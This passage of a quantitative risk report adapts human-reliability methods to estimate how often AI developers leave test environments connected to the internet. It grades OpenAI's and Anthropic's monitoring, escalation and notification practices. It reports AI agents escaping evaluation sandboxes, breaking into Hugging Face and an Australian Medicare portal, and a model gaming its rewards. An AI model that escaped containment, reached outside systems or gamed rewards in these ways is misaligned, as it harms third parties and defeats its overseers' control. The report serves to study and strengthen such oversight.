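A score of D means only slightly worse than average, so a threefold increase is surprisingly large. The increase is this large because the factors scored D have a lot of weight and a D counts as 4 on the widest range. If D counted as 2.5 for the two small probabilities, as it did in the case study, the result would be 0.060 instead of 0.0842. Most of the increase comes from the greater chance of initially leaving the valve wrong. Skipping the self-check has the largest multiplier but matters little, since technicians rarely skip it even under these conditions.

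The example also estimates that a second person's check reduces the leak frequency from 0.0283 to 0.0056 a year under average conditions, and from 0.0842 to 0.0270 with the D scores. Neither result follows from the printed inputs, but both can be reproduced by assuming a 10% chance that the maintenance programme does not require the check. On that assumption, the check prevents 80% of leaks under average conditions but only 68% with the D scores, because the second person is rushed too. It still prevents more leaks in the worse conditions, 0.057 a year compared with 0.023, because there are more errors to catch.

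### Allowing for wrong scores

BORA assumes that scores are correct, so if the team gives time pressure a D, the calculation doesn't allow for the chance that they misjudged it. *Risk_OMT* (Vatn, 2011) describes a successor to BORA that treats a score from a survey or interview as an uncertain observation of the factor's true state, which nobody observes directly.

Vatn places the letters on a scale from 0 to 1, with A at 1/12, B at 3/12 and so on up to F at 11/12. The analyst also states how far a score typically lies from the truth, as a standard deviation. If s is the score's position on the scale and V is the square of that standard deviation, the score counts as much as

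n = s(1 − s)/V

imaginary trials. For a factor with no other information, the model starts from Jeffreys's prior, and the estimate of the true state becomes

(0.5 + n × s)/(1 + n)

Suppose a developer's management of tasks scores F, which is 0.92 on the scale. If the score comes from a careful assessment with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.90. With a rough survey and a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate is 0.77, or about an E. The less reliable the assessment, the closer the estimate moves to the middle of the scale. This adjustment is sensible for an outside analyst who has interviewed only a few employees.

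The model also has two levels of factors. Time pressure is on the lower level and affects errors directly. Management of tasks is on the upper level and affects errors only through time pressure and similar conditions. Before anyone scores time pressure, its expected score is about as bad as the score for management of tasks.

Suppose the analyst is sure that task management really is an E, but time pressure, a factor under it, scores C. If time pressure typically differs from its parent factor by 0.1 and its score also has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate for time pressure is 0.56, close to a D. The estimate is worse than the score because a C is a little hard to believe in a place where managers plan work badly. If the score is more precise, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimate is 0.47, much nearer to C. The analyst can't tell from the scores alone how much of the difference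 between a factor and its parent is real and how much is scoring error. Vatn suggests assuming that the variance from scoring error is one-quarter of the real variance, which he calls a pragmatic choice.

BORA adds the same amount to Q for each grade from C to F. When the range is wide, Vatn recommends geometric interpolation instead, so that each grade multiplies the probability by the same ratio. If the upper limit is 5 times the average, an organisation graded D on everything has a multiplier of 1.58 instead of BORA's 2.33. The four scores in the first worked example give 1.23 instead of 1.6, if the analyst treats them as exact. A small part of this drop comes from F lying slightly short of the end of the scale.

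With geometric interpolation along the whole scale, the logarithm of the error probability is a weighted sum of the scores:

ln(q) = ln(q_low) + ln(q_high/q_low) × sum of (weight × score)

where q_low and q_high are the lowest and highest probabilities. This means that an analyst can estimate the weights by ordinary regression instead of asking experts. The developer would need records of how often staff made the error in several periods or teams with different scores. An AI developer that sets up hundreds of environments a year might eventually have such records for set-up errors, though not for incidents.

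Vatn also lets bad factors reinforce each other. Poor communication may do more harm when staff have no time to ask questions, but a plain weighted sum adds the same amount for it whether or not they have time. Experts can name two or three factors that interact and choose an interaction weight. When all of them are worse than C, each gains extra weight, which grows as their scores approach F. With an interaction weight of 0.5 (an invented figure) for communication and time pressure, the multiplier in the example rises from 1.23 to 1.47. The model does not reduce the other weights to compensate, so very bad scores can push the probability above the upper limit. Vatn accepts this as a conservative error.

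### Multiplying the factors together

Two other methods, HEART and SPAR-H, multiply the effects of different conditions instead of averaging them. HEART, the human error assessment and reduction technique, starts from a probability for a general type of task. Each condition that makes errors more likely has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum applies:

probability = starting probability × product of [(maximum multiplier − 1) × proportion + 1]

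According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a complex task that demands a lot of skill has an average failure probability of 0.16, and time pressure can multiply it by up to 11. The maximum would give 1.76, which is above 1, so the analyst treats failure as certain. If only 40% of the maximum effect of time pressure applies, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5 and the probability is 0.8.

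Multiplying factors together can increase an estimate greatly. In HEART, being unfamiliar with a task can make an error up to about 17 times as likely, and time pressure can make it up to 11 times as likely. With both at their maximum, an error becomes about 187 times as likely, which would turn a probability of 0.001 into about 0.187.

SPAR-H, the source of the generic nuclear error rates of 0.001 and 0.01, adjusts those rates for eight factors, including available time, stress and complexity. It multiplies the rate by 10 when someone has barely enough time, treats failure as certain when the time is inadequate, and lowers the rate when there is extra time. Boring and Blackman point out that the method's main manual does not clearly explain where the multipliers came from.

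Lack of time and stress often go together, so multiplying by both can count part of the same influence twice. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* describes an adjustment that reduces this double counting. If N is the starting probability and M is the product of the multipliers, the adjusted probability is

N × M/(N × (M − 1) + 1)

An analyst applies the correction formula when three or more factors are worse than normal. Suppose someone diagnosing a fault has barely enough time (a multiplier of 10), is under extreme stress (5) and faces a highly complex problem (5). Multiplying a starting probability of 0.01 by the product of these factors, 250, would give an impossible 2.5. The formula gives 0.72. It multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result always stays below 1, but it does not measure how much the factors overlap.

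The methods give very different answers for severe time pressure. The BORA rows below use a range of 0.2 to 5:

| Method | Multiplier | A probability of 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| BORA, check skipped, time pressure weighted 0.09 | 1.36 | 0.014 |
| BORA, check skipped, time pressure weighted 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| SPAR-H, barely enough time | 10 | 0.10 |
| HEART, maximum effect | 11 | 0.11 |

Applying these multipliers only to the chance of leaving a connection live would raise the invented developer's frequency from 0.25 incidents a year to 0.34 with the smallest multiplier and 2.75 with the largest.

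Some of this eightfold gap arises because the methods define time pressure differently. In SPAR-H, available time is the time a crew has to diagnose and respond to an abnormal event. HEART's multiplier applies when there is too little time to detect and correct an error. In BORA, time pressure covers the planning, execution and completion of a maintenance job, which is closer to preparing a test environment under a deadline. An analyst should therefore not apply the full elevenfold increase just because a developer is busy. HEART or SPAR-H might better suit on-call staff who have a few minutes to decide whether to stop a run.

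The rest of the gap comes from how the methods combine factors. BORA divides a fixed amount of influence among them, and in the first row the experts gave time pressure very little of it. HEART and SPAR-H have no such limit. They multiply the factors, so three conditions that each triple the chance of error raise it 27-fold. With a BORA range that tops out at 3, the same conditions could raise it at most threefold. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, adds the increases instead, which would give a sevenfold rise. The regulator funded PNNL, a US national laboratory, to evaluate the technical basis for this formula, so how to combine factors has been under review even in nuclear power.

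There is no data on AI developers with which to choose between these rules. The analyst should therefore calculate the frequency with at least one averaging method and one multiplying method and report both results, rather than pick the rule that gives a convenient answer.

### When one management fault weakens several barriers

In the example of rushed and calm weeks, the same conditions weakened both the check and the monitoring. A single management fault can also weaken both, for instance if one manager assigns too few people to check environments and too few to respond to alerts.

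Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi distinguishes two ways this happens. A shared fault can make several things fail at the same time, as when technicians use one wrong procedure to maintain every pump. It can also make each thing fail more often, but at different times. At an AI developer, a faulty template that gives every new environment internet access would have the first effect, and a badly staffed quarter would have the second. The template is more dangerous for an insurer because it can expose hundreds of runs at once.

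In ARAMIS, a European method for chemical plants and similar sites, the analyst adjusts each barrier's failure probability for how well the barrier is managed. The analyst multiplies the probability by a modification factor based on manpower planning, competence, communication, procedures and other management functions. Time pressure is not one of these functions, but it affects the factor indirectly, through how well managers plan staffing and resolve conflicts between goals.

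In *Modelling of Safety Barriers Including Human and Organisational Factors*, Markert, Duijm and Thommesen (2013) argue that adjusting each barrier separately gives too low a result. They divide a barrier's failures by cause. In their example, a barrier fails 10% of the time, and faulty operating procedures account for 15% of those failures. The rest come from poor instruction of operators, a poor user interface and random causes. A second barrier gets its procedures from the same management process. If that process breaks down, both barriers may have faulty procedures, and both may fail.

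The shared cause raises the chance that both barriers fail from 0.005 to 0.005244, an increase of about 5%. The increase is small because faulty procedures cause only a minor share of the failures, and a broken management process does not always produce a faulty procedure. It would be larger if the barriers also shared their other management processes.

Even if both barriers get the same score, the analyst should calculate the frequency for each possible state of the organisation and then average the results. Suppose the analyst thinks that each barrier's multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 5, depending on whether time pressure is average or terrible. Each multiplier averages 3, and multiplying the two averages gives 9 for the pair. This is too low, because both barriers face the same time pressure. The pair's multiplier is therefore either 1 or 25, which averages 13.

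Experts can help estimate how much two barriers share causes of failure. Markert and colleagues suggest asking how likely a second, similar barrier is to fail because of a fault in its procedure if the first has failed because of a fault in its own. Ordinary staff can answer this question without knowing anything about fault trees.

Risk_OMT has a formula for the same purpose. It starts with a 0.05 chance that one failure causes another, or 0.03 for slips, and adjusts this for how close together the tasks are, whether the same crew does both, how stressed people are and how complex the work is. With neutral complexity, if the same crew plans a job and checks the plan under the worst time pressure, the chance is 0.05 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. If a different crew checks the plan and there is no time pressure, it is 0.05 × 2 ÷ 3 ÷ 2, or about 0.017.

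Suppose people make a planning error 1% of the time and an independent check would miss 10% of errors. The chance of an uncaught error is 0.7% if the same rushed crew does the check and about 0.12% if a different, unhurried crew does it. Vatn set the starting values lower than those in the literature because most published figures concern what happens after an emergency begins. These values are judgements, but the sixfold difference is a strong argument for having someone outside the team check a test environment.

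*BORA-BN, an integrated approach for risk assessment in the process industry* (Bouafia, Bougofa and Chakhrit, 2025) converts BORA into a Bayesian network, a model in which new information about one factor or barrier changes the probabilities of the others. The network can represent shared causes directly and be updated with new data. But it may need a great many probabilities, because an event with four factors, each graded from A to F, has 1,296 possible combinations of grades. Markert and colleagues avoid this by treating each management function as either faulty or not. Four functions then have 16 combinations, a more realistic number for a developer's experts to consider.

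## Scoring an AI developer on time pressure, communication and inspection

Before an analyst can use any of these formulas, someone has to decide whether a developer's time pressure deserves a C or an F. Offshore assessors can compare an installation with many similar ones, but AI developers are few and publish little about how their staff work. An assessor grading AI developers therefore has to write down what each grade means before giving any.

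### What a C should mean

In BORA, a grade of C means the industry average and leaves the starting probability unchanged. This makes sense only if someone has measured the industry and the starting probability comes from that same industry. Suppose an analyst uses the nuclear figure of 0.1 for the chance that a checker misses an error, but every AI developer checks its test environments so hastily that the true chance is 0.4. A typical developer gets a C, so the analyst keeps the 0.1 and the estimate is four times too low. If the starting figure had come from AI developers' own logs, it would have been 0.4, and the analyst would have been right to leave it unchanged.

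OpenAI and Anthropic both had gaps in how they monitored evaluations, and this was at least one weakness they shared. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended. Two companies are too few to establish an industry average, but if the others are similar, a scale based on that average would give all of them a C for monitoring evaluations.

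An absolute scale avoids the problem by tying each grade to a written condition. Suppose five developers test 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40% of their environments before use. On a relative scale, the middle developer, at 25%, gets a C. On an absolute scale where a C requires testing every environment, all five fall below C. If all five double their shares next year, their absolute grades can improve, but their relative grades stay the same.

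With absolute scales, experts still have to choose the range of the multiplier by judgement, and the written conditions go out of date. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the isolated computer in which an agent works, but its agents combined previously unknown software flaws to get out. A test that deserved an A against last year's models may deserve a C against this year's. An assessor who tightens a condition should grade one period under both versions, so that nobody mistakes a lower grade caused by the new wording for a decline in the company.

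The best compromise is probably an absolute scale on which a grade of C describes the conditions to which the starting frequency applies. If the analyst starts from nuclear human-error probabilities, C means trained staff, written procedures and enough time. An insurer that wants to rank its policyholders can also record relative grades, but should keep them out of the formula.

The anchors (the written conditions for grades A, C and F) in the next three tables are proposals along these lines. Nobody has tested them against incident records.

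### Time pressure

Hurried staff make more slips, and they also shorten or skip the checks that would catch them. Work can also arrive faster than people can review it, and the resulting backlog is easier to observe than a feeling of being rushed. Suppose a developer creates 60 environments a week and its reviewers can handle 50. After ten weeks, 100 environments are waiting for review. The developer must then delay the work, hire more reviewers, let some environments through unchecked or spend a sixth less time on each.

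| What to observe | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days for pre-release tests | The list of tests sets the release date | Most tests get their planned days, and staff record any cuts | The release date comes first, and staff drop tests that don't fit |
| Holding a release or run | Work stops until someone has explained the fault | Work stops, then restarts once staff fix the known faults | Work continues despite a known fault |
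| Review workload | Reviewers have spare capacity | Reviewers clear the backlog within an agreed time | The backlog grows, and unreviewed work goes ahead |

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, faster than its systems could vet them. That meets the criterion for an F on review workload. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use, and reinstated the flagged ones only after fixing them. In February it had also thrown away three days of training because a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic would delay work to fix a fault.

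All of this concerns training, but the break-ins happened in evaluations, which Anthropic admits its security work that spring had missed. An assessor who gives the evaluation staff an F for time pressure is inferring that they were rushed too.

OpenAI's package server, which supplied software to the agents' sandboxes, failed on 4 July under heavy agent activity, and staff opened a security incident the next day. According to OpenAI, they removed a shared credential, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The timeline shows that the company restarted quickly without fully understanding what the agents had been doing, but not that a deadline was the reason. Staff may have believed that the repair was good enough.

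An official accident investigation can reveal more about working conditions. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 reports and documents about the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people monitoring each car from two to one. New software could also go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests. An assessor could confirm both facts from company records. The most direct evidence of time pressure in the case is the claim that drivers felt pressure to maximise their miles, but it deserves less weight because it came from press reports.

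### Communication

Errors are more likely when the person making a decision lacks a fact that a colleague or contractor has. For example, if Anthropic and Irregular had both signed one description of the network and tested it, either could have found the misunderstanding that left the internet connection open.

| What to observe | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover between developer and test contractor | Both sign one specification of network access, and each tests it | One side tests a written specification | Each side relies on its own understanding |
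| Raising concerns | Anyone can pause a run, and warnings reach a named decision-maker within a day | Warnings reach a named decision-maker within a week | Warnings do not reach the people who decide |
| Telling affected parties | Within a day of discovery, to someone who confirms receipt | Within a week | After more than 15 days |

The 15 days in the last row match the longest of the legal reporting deadlines described earlier, although those apply to reports to authorities.

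An internal OpenAI team in late May and the responders on 27 June saw the two early warnings, and both groups also noticed the agents' message board. But the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know the board existed or understand why the agents' messages mattered. Two groups in the company had information that a third needed, which meets the criterion for an F on raising concerns.

OpenAI has not established why the warnings went no further. The first team may have had nobody to tell, thought the behaviour unimportant, or told someone who did nothing. OpenAI now plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. An assessor could reasonably infer, though not confirm, that those rules were unclear before.

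Descriptions of the same events also vary in strength. OpenAI conceded in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but wrote "could have" in its technical report of the same day. Axios reported that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The assessor should grade the dated events and ignore how strongly each source words them.

OpenAI's record on telling affected parties is mixed. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence connecting its agents to the attack. It was much slower after another break-in, which became public only in late September and is not among the five incidents in the earlier table. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics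 portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days after recording the incident to tell the agency, which gets an F. The Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email, but most of that delay was within the Australian government and should not lower OpenAI's grade.

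Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the 29-day delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to inform people even when its information is partial. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now promised immediate notification and regular updates. An assessor can accept Kwon's account as the company's stated reason, but should not raise the grade until the next few notifications arrive on time.

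Late notification also can't have caused the break-in being reported. It leaves the victim's security hole open for longer, so it affects the chance of a repeat and the amount of harm. The grade for notification therefore belongs in those parts of the estimate, not in the multiplier for leaving a connection open. An analyst who uses it as a general grade for communication assumes that a company slow to tell outsiders is also bad at passing information between its own teams.

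### Inspection

Inspection determines how many errors someone catches before they cause an incident. A review that covers only a sample of runs can easily miss a small cluster of bad ones. If reviewers read a random share f of the transcripts, and k of the transcripts contain a break-in, then

chance of reading at least one of them = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. A 10% sample of runs (an invented share) would have a 47% chance of including at least one of the six. For an incident with a single run, the chance would be 10%. Reviewers would also have to recognise the break-in when they read the run, and it would already have happened by then.

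| What to observe | A | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks of test environments | An automatic test tries to reach the internet before every run, and a model tries to escape under supervision | A second person checks every new environment | Nobody checks apart from whoever set it up |
| Monitoring and logs | A live monitor covers every run and can stop it | Staff review all high-risk logs within a week | Nobody reviews the logs |
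| Outside audit | Outsiders choose what to examine and publish freely | Outsiders examine agreed subjects every year | No outsider sees internal records |

Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape from the sandbox, and confirm that the task can be solved. This resembles the A grade for environments. Anthropic acknowledges that in the July cases it had largely relied on the environment's configuration alone and lacked several things it needed, including a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed, which puts it close to an F. Its sampled reviews and occasional live monitoring put it at about an E for logs.

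An inspection system doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what it finds. At Anthropic, reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, which left the faulty environments in use for longer. At OpenAI, the alert of 27 June worked, but staff let the evaluation continue. More sensitive monitoring would not have helped that day if staff had made the same decision.

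OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a live test, because the company had improved the monitors with hindsight from this incident. It has since introduced a rule that is easier to assess, under which responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor could count these alerts and how often responders paused the activity in time.

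Inspecting a model is also different from inspecting its environment. Anthropic admits that its pre-release model audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking test with no legitimate solution. Good results on that test would lower the estimated chance that a model misuses an open connection, but would not change the estimate of how often staff leave one open.

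Outsiders sometimes infer more than a disclosure supports. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, objects that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The incidents went unnoticed until OpenAI's announcement prompted a search, but a routine review might eventually have found them, depending on how large its samples were and whether they included evaluations run by contractors. An assessor can ask about both.

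### The grades that the evidence supports

Applying the anchors to the two companies' conduct in 2026, before the changes they have since announced, gives these provisional grades:

| Observation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Days for pre-release tests | No evidence | No evidence |
| Holding a release or run | F on 27 June, C on 5 July | B |
| Review workload | No evidence | F in early spring |
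| Handover to contractor | Does not apply to the July breach | F |
| Raising concerns | F | No evidence |
| Telling affected parties | A for Hugging Face, F for Medicare | C for two of three companies |
| Checks of test environments | C | F |
| Monitoring and logs | E | E |
| Outside audit | D, after the breach | Review planned in August |

Several of these grades could change by one step if another assessor read the same documents. OpenAI's two grades for notifying affected parties are an A and an F, and their average would describe neither case. It is better to ask for the notification delay in every case. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so there should be many delays to measure.

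The evidence is thinnest for time pressure. Even OpenAI's grades for holding a run record only what staff did, so the assessor has to infer that they were short of time. An analyst shouldn't fill the gaps with a C, because an unexamined company isn't necessarily average. If everything else scores C, an A for time pressure gives a multiplier of 0.7 and an F gives 2.5, using the heavier of the two offshore weights (0.38) and a range from 0.2 to 5 times the average. An analyst who knows nothing about time pressure should report the whole range from 0.7 to 2.5.

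### Where the evidence comes from

Each source gives the assessor access to different parts of the company:

| Source | Access | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially all records | Low, unless auditors report to the board | One company, on subjects that managers may choose |
| Staff survey | What staff know and will admit | Better if an outsider runs it anonymously | One company, including time pressure |
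| Embedded evaluators | Records that the company opens to them | Depends on who sets the terms | One company, a few subjects in depth |
| Public safety index | Mostly published material | Good if developers don't fund it | Several companies on one scale |
| Company documents | What the company decides to publish | Low | One company, usually its main risks |
| Official inquiry | Records and witnesses that officials can obtain | High | Usually one incident, after the harm |

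The investigation by Wijk and colleagues, of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, is the closest example so far of embedded evaluators working on an incident. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, and they disclosed whether any important removals remained unexplained.

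These terms suited a study of how the agents behaved, but they left out most of what an assessor needs. OpenAI limited the period in scope to 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the warning in late May. Its own investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. The resulting account describes the agents in unusual detail but helps very little in grading the company's communication or time pressure. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they considered whether harsh treatment would discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although they stand by their conclusions.

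Investigating root causes would take longer. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. To grade an organisation, investigators should also be able to choose the dates, interview staff without managers present and see who received which warnings.

Company documents are most credible when they admit something embarrassing, because a company has little reason to invent its own failures. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in inspection, disclosed in that report, that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The company's claims about how well the repair works need independent checking.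 Assessors should also be careful not to penalise candour, since a long report gives them far more faults to grade than a short one.

Public safety indexes are useful because they assess several companies on the same questions. But an index based on published policies measures what companies disclose and promise, not whether staff followed the policies in a busy week. If an index uses letter grades, they reflect its own criteria, so entering its C into BORA as "industry average" changes what the grade means.

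Staff surveys and internal audits could fill the largest gaps because they can cover ordinary weeks in which nothing went wrong. Surveyors might ask staff how often in the past month people skipped a required check for lack of time. Auditors could compare the answers with timestamps in the company's records, which would help correct for staff rating their workplace too generously, as offshore staff sometimes do. If the two sources agreed, they would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

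### Scoring an incident and then counting it

Most of what outsiders know about these companies came out because of an incident, so it is easy to count the same event twice. For example, an assessor might lower the inspection grade because of a break-in, which raises the estimated frequency, and an analyst might then raise it again by adding the break-in to the incident count.

Suppose a developer is equally likely to have good inspection, with 0.15 incidents a year, or poor inspection, with 0.75 (invented figures). The expected frequency is 0.45 incidents a year. One incident in a year is more likely under poor inspection, so observing one raises the chance of poor inspection from 50% to 73% and the expected frequency to 0.59. If the assessor has already lowered the inspection grade because of that incident and the analyst then counts it again as new data, the chance rises to 88% and the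 frequency to 0.68, even though there is no new evidence.

An investigation can still reveal facts that deserve a lower grade. If investigators find that staff reviewed only a sample of logs, the assessor should grade that fact as they would at a developer with no known incidents. The analyst can then count the incident separately, because the practice and the incident are two pieces of evidence. To check that they are grading the practice and not the outcome, the assessor can ask whether the grade would be the same if the agents had happened to do no harm.

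Even this leaves a bias against companies that have had incidents, because investigators look for faults there and not elsewhere. The assessor should therefore ask every developer the same questions and grade any unanswered item as a range. It also helps to fix the grades on a set date, using only evidence about conditions before then, and to count only incidents that happen afterwards. For example, if the assessor fixes the grades on 1 January, a break-in in March counts as data for that year, and what an investigation finds about the company's practices can change the grades on the following 1 January.

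## Updating the estimate when incidents occur: a worked example

The invented developer sets up 250 test environments a year and has a starting frequency of 0.25 incidents a year, the product of its work steps. The assessor's grades, fixed on 1 January, give an adjustment multiplier of 1.6. The analyst combines the starting frequency with the multiplier, then revises the result at the end of the year. The figures for the developer's record are also invented.

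### One adjustment or three

The result depends heavily on how many of the steps the analyst multiplies by 1.6:

| Steps adjusted | Calculation | Incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 × 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The check | 250 × 0.01 × 0.64 × 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Set-up and check | 250 × 0.016 × 0.64 × 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Set-up, check and monitoring | 250 × 0.016 × 0.64 × 0.4 | 1.02 |

BORA and Risk_OMT adjust each event separately, and SPAR-H does the same for each task, as Boring and Blackman explain, so the analyst should adjust every step that the bad conditions affect. But experts weighted the factors behind the 1.6 for a skipped check, so strictly it applies only to that check. Set-up and monitoring need their own weights, and the figure of 1.02 assumes that those weights would also give 1.6. Hurried staff probably do make more set-up errors, but hurry affects monitoring only through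 the people who answer the monitoring program's alerts.

Time pressure can affect each of the three steps separately. If it does, adjusting all three does not overcount it, and adjusting only one gives too low an answer. A shared cause can even push the result above 1.02, for the same reason that averaging over rushed and calm weeks gave too low a total. If the multiplier is equally likely to be 1 or 2.2, and is the same at all three steps, it still averages 1.6, but the result is 1.46 incidents a year.

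Double counting does happen when a step's probability already includes the influence. The 0.4 for the check suits a colleague who relies on what the first person told them, so it already allows for some dependence between set-up and check. Vatn represents such dependence by adding a term to the chance that both fail, equal to a dependence factor times the smaller of the two probabilities. For one rushed crew doing both jobs, the factor is 0.6, and the chance of an uncaught error would be

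0.016 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.016 = 0.0198

This is impossible, because it is more than the 0.016 chance of making an error in the first place. The formula is an approximation for small probabilities, and a 64% chance of missing an error is far too large for it. To use the formula, an analyst should start from the failure rate of an independent checker.

How to model dependence is unsettled in nuclear power too. THERP's formulas for it rest on assumed values, and Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* aims to revise them from experiments. In a model published in 2021, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has analysts work out how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions. That is close to asking whether a checker who shares the first person's misunderstanding would think to test the connection.

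The calculations below use 0.40 as the main case because the evidence supports the 1.6 only for the check. They keep 1.02 as a high case.

### A prior for the frequency

To learn from incidents, the analyst needs a prior distribution for the frequency as well as an average. The usual choice is a gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative. Its height at frequency λ is proportional to

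λ^(a − 1) × exp(−bλ)

and its mean is a/b. If incidents occur independently at frequency λ, the chance of k incidents in T years is proportional to λ^k × exp(−λT). Multiplying the two expressions gives another gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b. The new mean is therefore

(a + k)/(b + T)

The analyst can think of a as the number of incidents, and b as the number of years, in an imaginary record that comes before the real one.

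Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, shows how to choose a and b when the analyst has little more than a mean. Jeffreys's prior is flat over the square root of the frequency. Atwood's prior is as flat as possible on that scale for a given mean frequency. This gives a = 0.5 and b = 1/(2 × mean), or half an incident in two years for a mean of 0.25. Atwood recommends such vague priors partly because they are easier to defend when people with various agendas challenge a risk assessment.

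This estimate is very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.96 incidents a year, a nearly thousandfold range, and half the probability lies below 0.11. A multiplier of 1.6 is tiny by comparison. It moves the interval to 0.0016 to 1.54, so almost every frequency that was plausible before the adjustment is still plausible after it.

The experts' ranges for the separate steps implied a much narrower interval, 0.06 to 1.1. An analyst who trusts those experts loses information by using Atwood's prior, especially at the low end, where a frequency of one incident in a thousand years is hard to believe for an AI developer. But the experts may be overconfident, and a single incident makes very low frequencies implausible anyway.

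Adjusting the mean to 0.40 changes b from 2 to 1.25 and leaves a at 0.5. With all three steps adjusted, b is 0.49.

### After the first year

Suppose the developer has one incident in its first year. The unadjusted estimate rises from 0.25 to (0.5 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 0.50 a year. The table shows the same calculation for other records:

| Record | Unadjusted | Check adjusted | All steps adjusted | Check adjusted ÷ unadjusted |
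|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| 1 year, no incidents | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 1 year, 1 incident | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| 3 years, 1 incident | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| 3 years, 3 incidents | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The adjustment matters less as the record gets longer. The ratio in the last column depends only on the years of exposure, not the number of incidents, and falls from 1.6 to 1.33 after one year and 1.18 after three. The estimate with all steps adjusted barely changes after one incident in a year, because it was already close to one incident a year.

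The analyst should not multiply by 1.6 again, because the record already reflects the rushed conditions. Multiplying the unadjusted 0.50 by 1.6 would give 0.80, which applies the adjustment to the evidence as well as the prior.

An insurer may also want the chance of at least one incident in the following year. Averaged over all the frequencies that remain plausible, it is

1 − (B/(B + 1))^A

where A is a + k and B is b + T. The result is 35% without an adjustment, 42% with the check adjusted and 54% with every step adjusted. Putting the mean of 0.67 straight into the formula for a known frequency would give 49% instead of 42%. The incident has narrowed the 90% interval considerably, but it still runs from about 0.08 to 1.7 a year.

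A vague prior also makes the estimate too sensitive to a single year. One year without incidents cuts it from 0.40 to 0.22, although a developer whose true frequency is 0.40 has a 67% chance of such a year. An insurer that lowered its premium by nearly half in response would mostly be rewarding luck. An analyst with good reason to trust the 0.40 can use a prior with a = 2 and b = 5, which has the same mean but falls only to 0.33 after a year without incidents.

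### When some incidents go undetected

So far the calculation assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it detects a share d of them, detected incidents occur at a frequency of dλ, so a year of watching is worth only d years. The estimate becomes

(a + k)/(b + dT)

If half of incidents are detected, the estimate for the developer with one incident is 1.5/(1.25 + 0.5), or 0.86 a year instead of 0.67. The estimate less than doubles because the prior came from the work steps and not from a count of detected incidents. If only a quarter are detected, the estimate is 1.0 a year.

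The estimate of 0.86 incidents includes those that nobody will notice. If the detection rate stays the same, the developer would expect to learn of 0.43 incidents next year. An insurer that pays only when a victim makes a claim might care more about the smaller figure, but a better search could find old incidents as well as new ones, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

### When the developer doubles its work

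The estimate of 0.67 applies to 250 set-ups. If the developer will set up 500 environments next year, it has twice as many opportunities for an incident, so the analyst doubles the estimate to 1.33. The chance of at least one incident rises from 42% to 61%.

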